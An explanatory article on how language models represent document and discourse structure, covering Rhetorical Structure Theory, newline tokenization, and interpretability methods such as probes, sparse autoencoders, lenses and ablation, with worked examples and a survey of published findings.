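# How Language Models Represent Document and Discourse Structure

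## What document structure is and where a model could hold it

Document structure is the organisation of a text above the level of the clause. It covers the visible arrangement into lines, paragraphs, headings and lists, the topics that the text passes through, and the links in meaning that make one statement a reason for another or an exception to it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. Good prediction depends on document structure, even though the training objective doesn't refer to it, because the text after the last item of a list, for example, usually differs from the text after the first. Researchers have found information about many such structures in the numbers that a model computes while making a prediction, but it is hard to establish what that information actually represents.

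### Layout, topics and relations between statements

Take a short notice:

> **Village news**
>
> The pool is shut this week. The pump failed on Sunday. Lessons will go ahead at the school, but evening swims will not.
>
> Parents should bring:
>
> - a towel
> - a swimming cap
>
> The bakery has new owners. They open at six.

Document structure is the arrangement of a text into parts such as headings, paragraphs and lists. Power, Scott and Bouayad-Agha (2003), in *Document Structure*, argued for treating this abstract arrangement separately from the text's appearance on the page. A paragraph belongs to the arrangement, while the blank line or indent that marks it belongs to the appearance. They compared the abstract level to the markup of HTML and LaTeX, where a writer tags a heading as a heading and leaves the typeface to the software. Line breaks in ordinary prose are also part of the appearance,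 because narrowing the page moves them without changing the paragraphs.

Topic segments divide the notice differently. Everything down to the swimming cap is about the pool, and the last paragraph is about the bakery. The blank lines before "Parents" and "The bakery" look identical, but only the second comes with a change of subject. Topic segments also tend to be longer than paragraphs. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Paragraph Segmentation Revisited*, counted 4.4 sentences per paragraph in transcripts of TED talks, against 21.5 per chapter in a set of YouTube videos and 13.6 per segment in a large Wikipedia collection. These are different kinds of text, so the comparison is only rough. The paper also notes that there is no agreed definition of a paragraph, and that writers break paragraphs for length and readability as well as for coherence of subject. A paragraph break is therefore weak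 evidence of a new topic. Kan (2001), in *Combining visual layout and lexical cohesion features for text segmentation*, combined evidence from layout and vocabulary to recover topic structure.

Discourse relations are the third kind of structure, and the least visible. A reader of the notice infers that the failed pump is the reason for the closure, although no word marks the connection. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) repeats a well-known pair of examples from the linguists Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides: "Max fell. John pushed him." and "John pushed Max. He fell." The push causes the fall in both versions, even though the order of the sentences is different.

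### Rhetorical Structure Theory

Most work on discourse in language models borrows its framework from Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST). The linguist William Mann introduced it in *Discourse Structures for Text Generation* as a theory in which each region of a text has a central part and a number of satellites related to it. He and fellow linguist Sandra Thompson gave the standard account in 1988.

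Discourse analysis starts by dividing the text into elementary discourse units, the smallest stretches of text that a discourse relation can connect. They are usually clauses and sometimes whole sentences. The first paragraph of the notice has three sentences but four units, because "but evening swims will not" is a separate unit from the clause before it. A unit can also interrupt another clause. In "The pump, which failed on Sunday, came from Germany", the relative clause is a unit that splits the main clause in two. *Two-pass Discourse Segmentation with Pairing and Global Features* (2014) analyses a sentence with this structure by treating the second unit as an elaboration of the first, then rejoining both to the third with a label called "same-unit".

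Relations then join neighbouring units into larger ones until a single tree covers the document. In most relations one side, the nucleus, matters more to the text than the other, the satellite. *Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing* (2019) defines importance by a deletion test: remove a nucleus and the text stops making sense, remove a satellite and it survives. Some relations, such as contrast, join two nuclei of equal weight. An analyst might draw the first paragraph of the notice like this:

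```
ELABORATION
├─ nucleus: CAUSE
│   ├─ nucleus:   The pool is shut this week.
│   └─ satellite: The pump failed on Sunday.
└─ satellite: CONTRAST
    ├─ nucleus:   Lessons will go ahead at the school,
    └─ nucleus:   but evening swims will not.
```

Another analyst could call the top relation a consequence. The inventory of relations is also a convention, and the RST web site describes it as open in principle. The largest early English corpus, the RST Discourse Treebank of 385 newspaper articles, uses 78 relations, which researchers usually collapse into 16 or 18 classes. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, compared models across languages using corpora with 18 relation labels for English, 4 for Chinese, 31 for German and 29 for Spanish. A score for predicting relations from a model's activations therefore always depends on the list of relations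 used.

The tree also differs from the arrangement into paragraphs. *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024) represents the two separately for the same documents. Its "prose structure" divides a document into paragraphs, paragraphs into sentences, and sentences into words, and is never more than three levels deep, whereas RST involves a good deal of nesting.

Discourse relations also differ in how explicitly a writer signals them. "But" in the notice is a connective, a word or phrase that signals a discourse relation, and it makes the contrast explicit. The causal link between the pool and the pump is implicit. Standard RST trees do not record this difference, which Zeldes and colleagues consider one of the theory's shortcomings. A rival scheme, the Penn Discourse Treebank, is based on this difference. Its annotators label the sense of each connective, and where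 two sentences have no connective, they look for one that would fit, such as "because" between the first two sentences of the notice. The scheme can also give a passage containing "but then" two relations at once, a concession and a sequence in time, where an RST tree allows only one. But the Penn scheme has no tree over the whole document.

Implicit cases are more informative for studying language models, since on explicit examples a network could appear to represent causes while responding only to the word "because".

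### From tokens to next-token scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before the network processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words, punctuation marks and newlines. The network then looks up a starting vector for each token, a long list of numbers learned in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives typical dimensions for a large model of its period: a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, vectors of 7,168 numbers, and 61 layers.

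Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. Leaving aside some rescaling, with *x* for the vector at one token:

- *x′ = x + A*, where *A* is the combined output of the layer's attention heads;
- *x″ = x′ + F(x′)*, where *F* is a small feed-forward network that works on each token alone.

The residual stream is a running sum to which each layer adds its output. Information from an early layer can therefore remain available to a late one, unless a layer in between cancels it.

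An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of information from their vectors to the token's own vector. A head might put most of its weight on the most recent newline, bringing information about the start of the current line to a word in the middle of it. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each layer. Attention is the only way a token's vector can reflect the text before it. The vector at a newline can depend on all the text up to that newline but on nothing after it, so any information it contains about the next paragraph is a prediction.

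After the last layer comes the output layer. It holds one learned vector *u* for every entry in the vocabulary, and the score of a candidate next token *v* is the dot product *u_v · x*, the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*P(v) = exp(u_v · x) / Σ_w exp(u_w · x)*

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token scores high when the final vector points in that token's direction.

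A feature is a property of the text that a model represents in its activations. Often a feature corresponds to a direction *d* in the residual stream, and the dot product *d · x* with a token's residual stream vector *x* measures how strongly the property is present at that token. A feature for "inside a list" would have high values on "a towel" and "a swimming cap" and low values elsewhere in the notice. Researchers look for such directions with probes (small classifiers trained on activations), sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions) and the logit lens (the model's output layer applied to an intermediate vector).

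A structure can affect the output without having its own feature. The model might store "this is the second paragraph" in the vector of every token in that paragraph, or only at the first token, where attention heads could read it later. It might also not store this at all, and instead compute that information from the positions of earlier newlines each time it is used. A search at the wrong token or layer can miss a representation that exists.

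### Where the newline goes

The tokenizer determines which tokens can be searched for structure, and the differences between tokenizers are most awkward at boundaries. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Fixed rules first split the text into pieces, and *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) explains that merges cannot cross from one piece into the next. If the rules put a full stop and a newline in different pieces, no token can contain both.

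Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, print the rules of several tokenizers side by side. Those of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, keep punctuation and line breaks apart. They also split off the last whitespace character before a word, so that a blank line with text after it comes out as two separate newline tokens. The GPT-4 rules let punctuation carry any line endings that follow it. Later models are divided. Retkowski and Waibel found that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 merge a full stop and a double newline into one token, while Gemma 3 keeps the double newline separate. With `\n` as the usual notation for a newline character, the end of the notice's first paragraph becomes:

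| Tokenizer | Tokens after "will not" |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | `.` then `\n` then `\n` |
| Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | `.\n\n` |
| Gemma 3 | `.` then `\n\n` |

The rules for closed models have to be inferred. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) approximated the rules for Anthropic's Claude by submitting test strings and comparing the token counts that the company's interface returned. In her version, newlines form separate pieces, but she cautions that the real rules remain unknown.

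These details change where a model predicts a paragraph break. In Gemma 3, the full stop comes first, and the vector at the full stop then favours either a double newline or the start of another sentence. In Llama 3, the choice comes one token earlier. The vector at "not" favours either `.` or `.\n\n`, and a paragraph break is unlikely after a bare full stop. Retkowski and Waibel had to account for this in their method for inserting paragraph breaks into transcripts. For Llama, they remove the final full stop and compare the probabilities of the two tokens, while for Gemma they leave it in place. An experiment that records activations "at the full stop" in both models would therefore record Gemma's before the choice and Llama's after it.

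Merged tokens also have side effects in training. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer introduced tokens that combine punctuation with line breaks. Its developers worried about prompts that end without a final line break, because these have a bare full stop where the training text would normally have a merged token. They therefore split a proportion of the merged tokens at random during training, so that the model was trained on both forms.

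The way a tokenizer handles line breaks may affect a model's coding ability. Meister trained models of 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. Across 19 of them, success on short Python problems correlated at 0.61 with a measure of how well tokens line up with the units of program code. She attributes this link to how the vocabularies handle line breaks. Her interpretation is plausible because line breaks are part of Python's grammar, but it rests on a correlation across a small set of models.

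### The same token, two meanings

Some email programs hard-wrap their messages by inserting a newline whenever a line reaches about 70 characters, usually in the middle of a sentence. Many plain-text files instead keep each paragraph on one long line, with a newline only at its end. The two newlines can be the same token with the same starting vector, even though only the second marks the end of a paragraph. Older language software removed this ambiguity before processing the text. *Indirectly Supervised English Sentence Break Prediction Using Paragraph Break Probability Estimates* (2021), for example, describes a system that first replaces line breaks inside paragraphs with spaces. A language model gets the raw text, so any difference between the two newlines in its activations has to come from context.

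A structural encoding is a representation that follows the structure itself when the surface cues change. A surface cue is a token or formatting pattern that merely tends to accompany the structure. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on newlines at the ends of paragraphs. If it is equally active on the newlines that wrap lines in an email, it tracks the token. If it is inactive there but active at paragraph ends marked another way, such as with an HTML tag, it is a candidate for structural encoding. The feature might instead respond to a newline after a full stop, or after an unusually short line, and either rule would correctly identify paragraph ends most of the time.

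The tokenizer can spoil even this simple comparison. Under rules like GPT-4's, a newline after a full stop can merge with it into one token, whereas a newline that wraps a line after an ordinary word is a separate token. A classifier could then tell the two cases apart from the token alone. A fair test needs pairs in which the preceding characters also match.

A feature's description rarely shows whether the feature represents structure or only the tokens that mark it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists one feature as "sentence-final periods" and another as "end-of-sentence/paragraph boundary tokens", whose examples include full stops, line breaks, ellipses and dashes. The second label sounds more structural, and the variety of tokens is some evidence for that reading, but a feature that responded to a fixed set of punctuation marks would get the same description.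 Discourse connectives raise the same problem, since a feature that is active on "because" may represent causes or only the word. Testing the feature on the example of the pool and its failed pump, which has a cause but no "because", would help to tell which.

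## How probes, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens find structural features

### Probes

The most direct way to look for a known structure is to label it in a set of texts and then try to predict the labels from the model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents each token's position in the current line. She runs the model over a few thousand documents and saves the residual stream vector *x* of every token after every layer. A short program labels each vector with *y*, the number of tokens since the last newline. In the notice about the pool, if each word is one token, "The bakery has new owners." gets the labels 1 to 6, including one for the full stop.

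A linear probe consists of a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, which a standard fitting procedure chooses so that the prediction

*ŷ = w · x + b*

has the smallest possible squared error on some of the documents. The researcher then tests it on the rest. The usual score for a numerical label is

*R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²*

where *ȳ* is the average label. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. If the true distances are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 2, the squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the average add up to 2, so *R²* is 0.5.

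For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a newline ends a paragraph, the probe is a logistic regression. It turns the same weighted sum into a probability, *1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))*. The score is often accuracy, which needs to be compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If one newline in five ends a paragraph, a probe that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time.

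Researchers usually fit a separate probe for each layer. A probe applied before the first layer can use only the token's identity. If accuracy rises over the next ten layers, the model has added information from the context, though that information could still be a surface cue.

Probes have two well-known weaknesses. Each one needs a predefined set of labels, as a chapter on these methods from the research group Bau Lab points out, so a probe cannot turn up a structure that nobody thought to label. And because the probe is itself trained, it can pick up information that the model never uses. (Control tasks, which replace the labels with arbitrary ones, help to measure how much of a score is the probe's own work.)

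### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. Its training data are activations from one place in the model, often the residual stream after a particular layer, and its task is to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. Each latent *i* has an encoder vector *eᵢ*, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector *dᵢ*, which it contributes to the reconstruction:

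- encoder: *fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)*
- decoder: *x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ*
- loss: *‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *cᵢ* and *b* are learned constants. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises latent activity, so a larger *λ* leaves fewer latents active.

Suppose an activation is (1, 2) and a dictionary has three decoder vectors, A = (2, 1), B = (−1, 1) and C = (1, 0). With *b* at zero, A + B rebuilds the activation exactly, at a penalty of 2*λ*. So does 2B + 3C, but at a penalty of 5*λ*. Training therefore favours the first solution, in which C is inactive. Real dictionaries also have many more vectors than the activation has numbers, so the penalty is needed to select among reconstructions.

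Later designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *K* largest activations. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent a learned threshold and sets anything below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used JumpReLU autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with targets of 80 or 160 active latents per token.

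He and colleagues measured reconstruction quality by the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains and by how much the model's next-token predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Doubling the number of active latents barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the predictions. An autoencoder can therefore lose information that matters for prediction while its reconstructions still score well on explained variance. It could easily miss a structural feature that accounts for little variance, because omitting the feature would barely raise the training loss.

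### Searching a dictionary for structure

A trained dictionary is a long list of unlabelled latents. To find those related to document structure, a researcher can reuse the labels from a probing experiment and correlate each latent's activation with them. If the label is position in the line, this works for a latent whose activation rises steadily along the line. It can miss a latent that is active only in the middle of lines, because the activation rises and then falls, so the correlation may be near zero.

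A tuning curve handles both cases. For latent *i* and position *p*, it plots

*Tᵢ(p) = the average of fᵢ over all tokens at position p*

where position might mean tokens since the last newline, sentences since the start of the paragraph, or percentage of the document. A latent active in the middle of lines gives a hump, and one that marks line starts gives a peak at 1. This is the main tool for finding latents that track position.

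An average activation of 2 at position 20 could mean that the latent has an activation of 2 on every line, or 20 on one line in ten. Sentences often start with "The", so a latent that only detects that word could peak at the start of sentences. A search through a large dictionary will also find some matches by chance. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* used a dictionary of 36,864 latents. If a meaningless latent has one chance in a thousand of passing a test, about 37 would pass even if every latent in that dictionary were meaningless, so the candidates need testing again on fresh text.

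### Automatic labels and the prompts behind them

Dictionaries are too large for people to read through, so researchers generally use another language model to label the latents. They usually collect the passages where a latent is most active, mark the tokens that activate it, and prompt the model for a short description of what the examples have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) is a standard reference for this method.

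A second prompt can then score the label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes two common tests. In detection, a language model gets the label and a mix of passages, and picks out those that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. The paper warns in its title that pipeline choices dominate the variance in such scores.

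Structural latents are especially hard to test with detection. Suppose a latent is active only at the ends of paragraphs but is labeled "newlines". If the inactive passages contain few newlines, this label will score almost as well as the correct one. To tell the two labels apart, the test would need inactive passages with many newlines that wrap lines or separate list items.

The choice of examples also affects the label. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that a latent's strongest examples are often very similar, so the labeller tends to describe the literal pattern they share. Its pipeline therefore gives the labeller five of the strongest contexts and five random ones from the rest. For a paragraph latent, the strongest examples might all be newlines after a full stop, while a weaker example at an HTML paragraph tag would suggest that the latent responds to more than newlines.

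Sometimes the labeller describes formatting that was added for the prompt. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* used GPT-5 mini to label latents from the small model SmolLM2. In each context, double angle brackets enclosed the active token, so an example from the notice would have looked like "a swimming `<<cap>>`". The prompt included an instruction to consider the bracketed tokens, but did not explain that the brackets were absent from the original text. In the paper's appendix, 16 of the 21 latents in a group called "Markers" have labels that describe text inside double angle brackets.

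These labels almost certainly come from the highlighting. One describes bracketed full stops that supposedly "obfuscate periods" in web addresses, but its examples are ordinary company addresses with the full stop highlighted. Another includes brackets around part of Avogadro's number. A third describes a latent that responds to any bracketed token, which would be true of every latent in the study. The paper, however, presents the placeholder markers as one of the subgroups its tool helped to discover. Labelling the same latents again with a different kind of highlight would show whether the highlighting produced these labels.

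This error matters for document structure because several of the false labels mention section headings, menus or formatting, so counting formatting latents from the labels would give too high a number. The error is avoidable. The labelling prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the brackets show where the latent was active, instructs the labeller to look at the text before the marked tokens, and includes ten passages where the latent was inactive.

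Even a good prompt may do worse on latents that depend heavily on context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared latents that stayed active with those that stopped activating when an adjective was added to a noun. Those that stopped activating were slightly more likely to have the lowest labelling scores. Structural latents are plausibly hard to label for the same reason, since the same newline should activate them in one place but not in another.

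*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes measures that don't use written labels, because every labelling prompt adds choices that can affect the result. *DECODE* (2026) is a visual tool that brings human oversight back into the process. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a newer method in which one model describes a whole activation and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. Accurate rebuilding shows that the description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation represents.

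### The logit lens

The logit lens uses the model's own vocabulary in place of a label. It takes the vector *x* at an intermediate layer and applies the output layer to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

*P(v) = exp(u_v · norm(x)) / Σ_w exp(u_w · norm(x))*

This is the model's usual formula for next-token probabilities, where *norm* is the rescaling before the output layer. Applied to the vector at an intermediate layer, it ranks the possible next tokens. For example, a newline might already rank first at layer 20 of 40.

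Consider a vocabulary of only three tokens and the activation (1, 2) from before, leaving out the rescaling. The last column applies the output vectors to the decoder vector of latent B, (−1, 1):

| Candidate | Output vector | Score of activation | Probability | Score of latent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newline | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.58 | 0 |
| "the" | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.21 | −2 |
| full stop | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.21 | 1 |

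The newline's probability is *e³ / (e³ + e² + e²)*, or about 0.58. Latent B leaves the newline's score unchanged but lowers the score of "the" by 2, which raises the newline's probability. A list of the tokens whose scores B raises would not show this effect.

Projecting decoder vectors in this way needs no example texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied it to whole dictionaries. For one latent from Google's Gemma 2, the top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". But only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models they studied passed a test of whether the top tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama 3.1, almost none passed in the early layers and over half passed in the last. In those early layers, projecting the encoder vector onto the input tokens was often more useful, as this shows which tokens activate a latent.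 Both projections might miss a latent that represents "third sentence of the paragraph", since no particular token expresses it.

A structural label can have little visible evidence behind it, as with one latent on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries. GPT-4o mini labelled this latent, from the first layer of the small research model Pythia-70M, as active on formatted lines or sections, "possibly indicating boundaries or separators in text". The page lists no known activations, so readers cannot check the label against examples. It gives an activation density of 0.131%, which would be about 5,500 tokens if it refers to the page's sample of 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each.

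The projection doesn't clearly support the label either. The tokens this latent promotes most include "cards", "RUPT", "tables" and "boats". Several of the tokens it suppresses most are made of newlines and long runs of spaces, which could fit a latent that is active on a separator and makes another one less likely. But the latent is in the first layer, where output projections are least reliable, so "separator" is a guess without the passages that activate the latent.

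### Why early layers read poorly

The logit lens treats later layers as adding nothing to the residual stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons this can go wrong. The later layers' additions may have a large average that the output layer relies on, so ignoring them biases the lens's predictions towards certain tokens. The model may also represent the same feature in different directions at different layers, so the output vectors may not match the feature's direction at an earlier layer.

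The effects were large in some models of that period. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on an example passage. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. This can mislead anyone studying layout, because a newline in the lens output at a newline position could be a copy of the input rather than a prediction of a blank line.

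The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer. It replaces *x* with *Ax + b* before applying the output layer, where the matrix *A* and the vector *b* are trained so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Belrose and colleagues found that this gave much better predictions and less bias than the logit lens. Because the lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than an external label, it is less likely to learn things that the model hasn't.

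Training on the final output has a cost, however. A lens can learn that vectors of one kind usually lead to a certain output, even if the computation that produces this output comes later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced in July, reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer and miss the intermediate steps. Its alternative is the Jacobian lens. For each layer *ℓ*, this measures how a tiny change to the vector at one token would change the final vectors at that token and all later ones, then averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

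*J_ℓ = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_ℓ,t, over t′ ≥ t*

The lens applies the output layer to *J_ℓ x* instead of *x*. If *J_ℓ* is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary logit lens. Because the average includes later tokens, the lens shows words the model might produce later as well as the next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, attributes most of the measured gain over the logit lens to including those later tokens.

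In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the newline after a 40-character line, the lens readings changed from "lines" and "length" in earlier layers to "forty" in intermediate ones. Without an instruction to count, such numbers almost never appeared. The model may still have had the information, because a lens can miss structure that the model is using. In a related test, Claude continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens, although the word did appear when the researchers asked about tense. A lens also detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

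Independent results are mixed. The reviewer's group replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but *J-Lens*, a post by a self-described beginner, found that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting later tokens, which should be its strength. The test used only 30 to 150 text sequences, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so these results are weaker evidence about current models than the Qwen replication.

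In the post, a drastically simplified version of the Jacobian lens seemed to win in 7 of the 11 layers, but its output had only nine different top tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens score well on this kind of measure whatever the input. Newlines and full stops are also common, so a study of structure should check that a lens ranks them higher at boundaries than elsewhere.

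### Ablation, patching and steering

Probes and lenses can show that information is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it. To test use, researchers change the activation and look at what happens to the output. For a latent with activation *fᵢ* and decoder vector *dᵢ*, the common interventions are:

- ablation: *x ← x − fᵢ dᵢ*
- steering: *x ← x + α dᵢ*, with *α* chosen by the researcher
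- patching: *x ← x′*, where *x′* is the activation recorded on another input

In the toy case, ablating latent B changes the activation from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The scores become 3 for the newline, 4 for "the" and 1 for the full stop, and the newline's probability falls from 0.58 to 0.26. Steering with one extra unit of B gives (0, 3). This also lowers the newline's probability, to 0.49, because the full stop's score now equals the newline's. The effect of steering thus depends on its strength and on the competing tokens, and reversing the sign doesn't necessarily reverse the effect. In a real model, later layers would also react to the change.

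Liu and Deng used ablation to check their token lists. For each tested layer of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took 100 latents with coherent lists, set each to zero, and measured the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they ablated a latent at the same position with a matched norm but no coherent list. This comparison is important because removing any sizeable vector might disturb the output. Ablating the latent with the coherent list produced the larger change in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 depending on the layer, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

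Patching suits structural questions because a researcher can choose two inputs that differ only in structure. After the same preceding tokens, one might contain a newline that wraps a line and the other a newline that ends a paragraph. Patching the vector from the paragraph-ending newline into the other text tests whether that vector is enough to make the model start a new paragraph. Replacing the whole vector carries over everything else it contains, so researchers sometimes exchange only selected directions. In the Jacobian lens experiments, Claude was asked to think of a sport and silently chose soccer. Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one made it answer "Rugby".

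Interventions can give both false negatives and false positives. If ablating a paragraph latent has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information, or later layers may recover it from the earlier newlines. If steering produces more newlines, the added vector might simply point towards the newline's output vector rather than represent paragraphs. A change in something further away, such as the first word of the next paragraph, would be better evidence. The reviewer of the Jacobian lens adds that a noisy direction does more harm in an intervention than in a reading, because ablation removes only part of the concept and steering adds the direction's errors along with the concept.

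### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Two large evaluations in 2025, both summarised by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, cast doubt on the practical value of sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet sounds happy. One classifier used the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, and the other used a sparse autoencoder's latents for the same token. The classifier using latents did no better in any setting, including those with scarce data or noisy labels. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four simple methods that detected them better than sparse autoencoders did, including logistic regression and asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than autoencoders for steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to this research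 by giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that these evaluations cover only one kind of task, in which the researcher already knows the concept. Probes have an advantage there because they use the original activation, while an autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information. Peng and colleagues think the strength of autoencoders is finding concepts that nobody specified. Their examples from 2025 are a method for generating hypotheses about which properties of headlines predict engagement, and a study of the concepts a model represents while it completes a poem or adds numbers. Rajiv Movva, one of the paper's lead authors, also led the headline work, so this evidence isn't entirely independent. The paper also acknowledges results more favourable to autoencoders on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

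Newer evidence, such as Liu and Deng's ablations, shows that individual latents can affect the output, which is a weaker claim than that they outperform the alternatives. He et al. report that selected latents steered Qwen3 towards refusing requests. Their measure counts any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a latent that only promotes those words would also score well.

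Document structure includes both known and unknown concepts. Distance from the last newline is a known concept that is easy to label, so a probe is the natural first choice. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when the model's categories might differ from those in a style guide. For example, the model might represent "short line that introduces a list" but have no general category for headings. Once a latent has suggested such a category, a researcher can label examples of it and train a probe. Based on the 2025 results, the probe should detect the category at least as well as the latent does.

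## Features that track position in a sentence, paragraph or document

A model that predicts full stops, line breaks and closing brackets needs some measure of its position in the current sentence, line or bracketed text. Researchers first found units that track this position in recurrent networks, which dominated language modelling before transformers. A recurrent network reads text one step at a time and updates a fixed-size set of numbers. It can't look back at earlier text, so those numbers have to hold anything it will need later.

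### Cells and neurons in older models

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They looked most closely at LSTMs, a type of recurrent network whose memory consists of numbers called cells. By coloring the text according to the value of one cell at a time, they found several cells with an obvious structural role. One cell started high after each newline and fell slowly with every character until the next newline. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an `if` statement, or grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

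The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones. The network's predictions are also consistent with it using the line cell. Lines in *War and Peace* ended about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted those line ends clearly better than a model that could use only the previous 20 characters. But the experiment did not test whether removing the cell made these predictions worse, so the evidence linking the cell to them is circumstantial.

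Early transformers had an easier source of information about position. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position in the input and adds it to the token's starting vector, so the 300th token comes with a marker for 300. Meta's OPT models do the same. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons in OPT's feed-forward networks that respond to this position whatever the text. If *f* is the share of all tokens on which a neuron is active and *f_p* is its share at position *p*, their measure is the mutual information

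*I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]*

where *T* is 2,048, the number of positions. A neuron whose activity has nothing to do with position scores 0. One that is active on exactly the first half of the positions scores log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues kept neurons scoring above 0.05.

In the second layer of the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, ten such neurons were each active over their own set of position ranges, and together they covered every position. This pattern was the most common in models below 6.7 billion parameters and absent from the larger ones, which relied on vaguer distinctions between early and late positions. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to GPT-2 and found position neurons with various patterns, concentrated in the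 first three layers.

Sparse autoencoders also recover positional information. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024), an informal note on a few days' work, examined an autoencoder for the vectors that enter GPT-2 small's first layer. Each of these vectors is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so every combination can be tested. About 50 of the 24,576 latents responded to position, and almost none responded to both position and token. The first few positions had their own latents, while later positions shared a latent with their neighbours.

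This autoencoder was trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, and its latents became unreliable beyond that length. Position latents activated at the wrong positions, and a latent for arrows such as "->" activated on the word fragment "leep". Chughtai and Lau note that an autoencoder for Pythia, which handles position differently, does not seem to have this problem.

None of these transformer results concerns document structure. A token's number doesn't show where a paragraph starts, since that could be token 15 in one document and token 900 in another, and GPT-2 already receives the number as part of its input. No input vector contains the distance from the last full stop, so the model has to compute it from the text.

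### Sentence, paragraph and context latents in Gemma 2

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found latents that track this kind of distance in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. They were studying dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Sparse autoencoders are meant to keep most latents off, so some researchers had treated dense ones as a fault of the training procedure and added penalties to remove them. Sun and colleagues looked for properties of the text that dense latents might represent, and position was one of the clearest they found.

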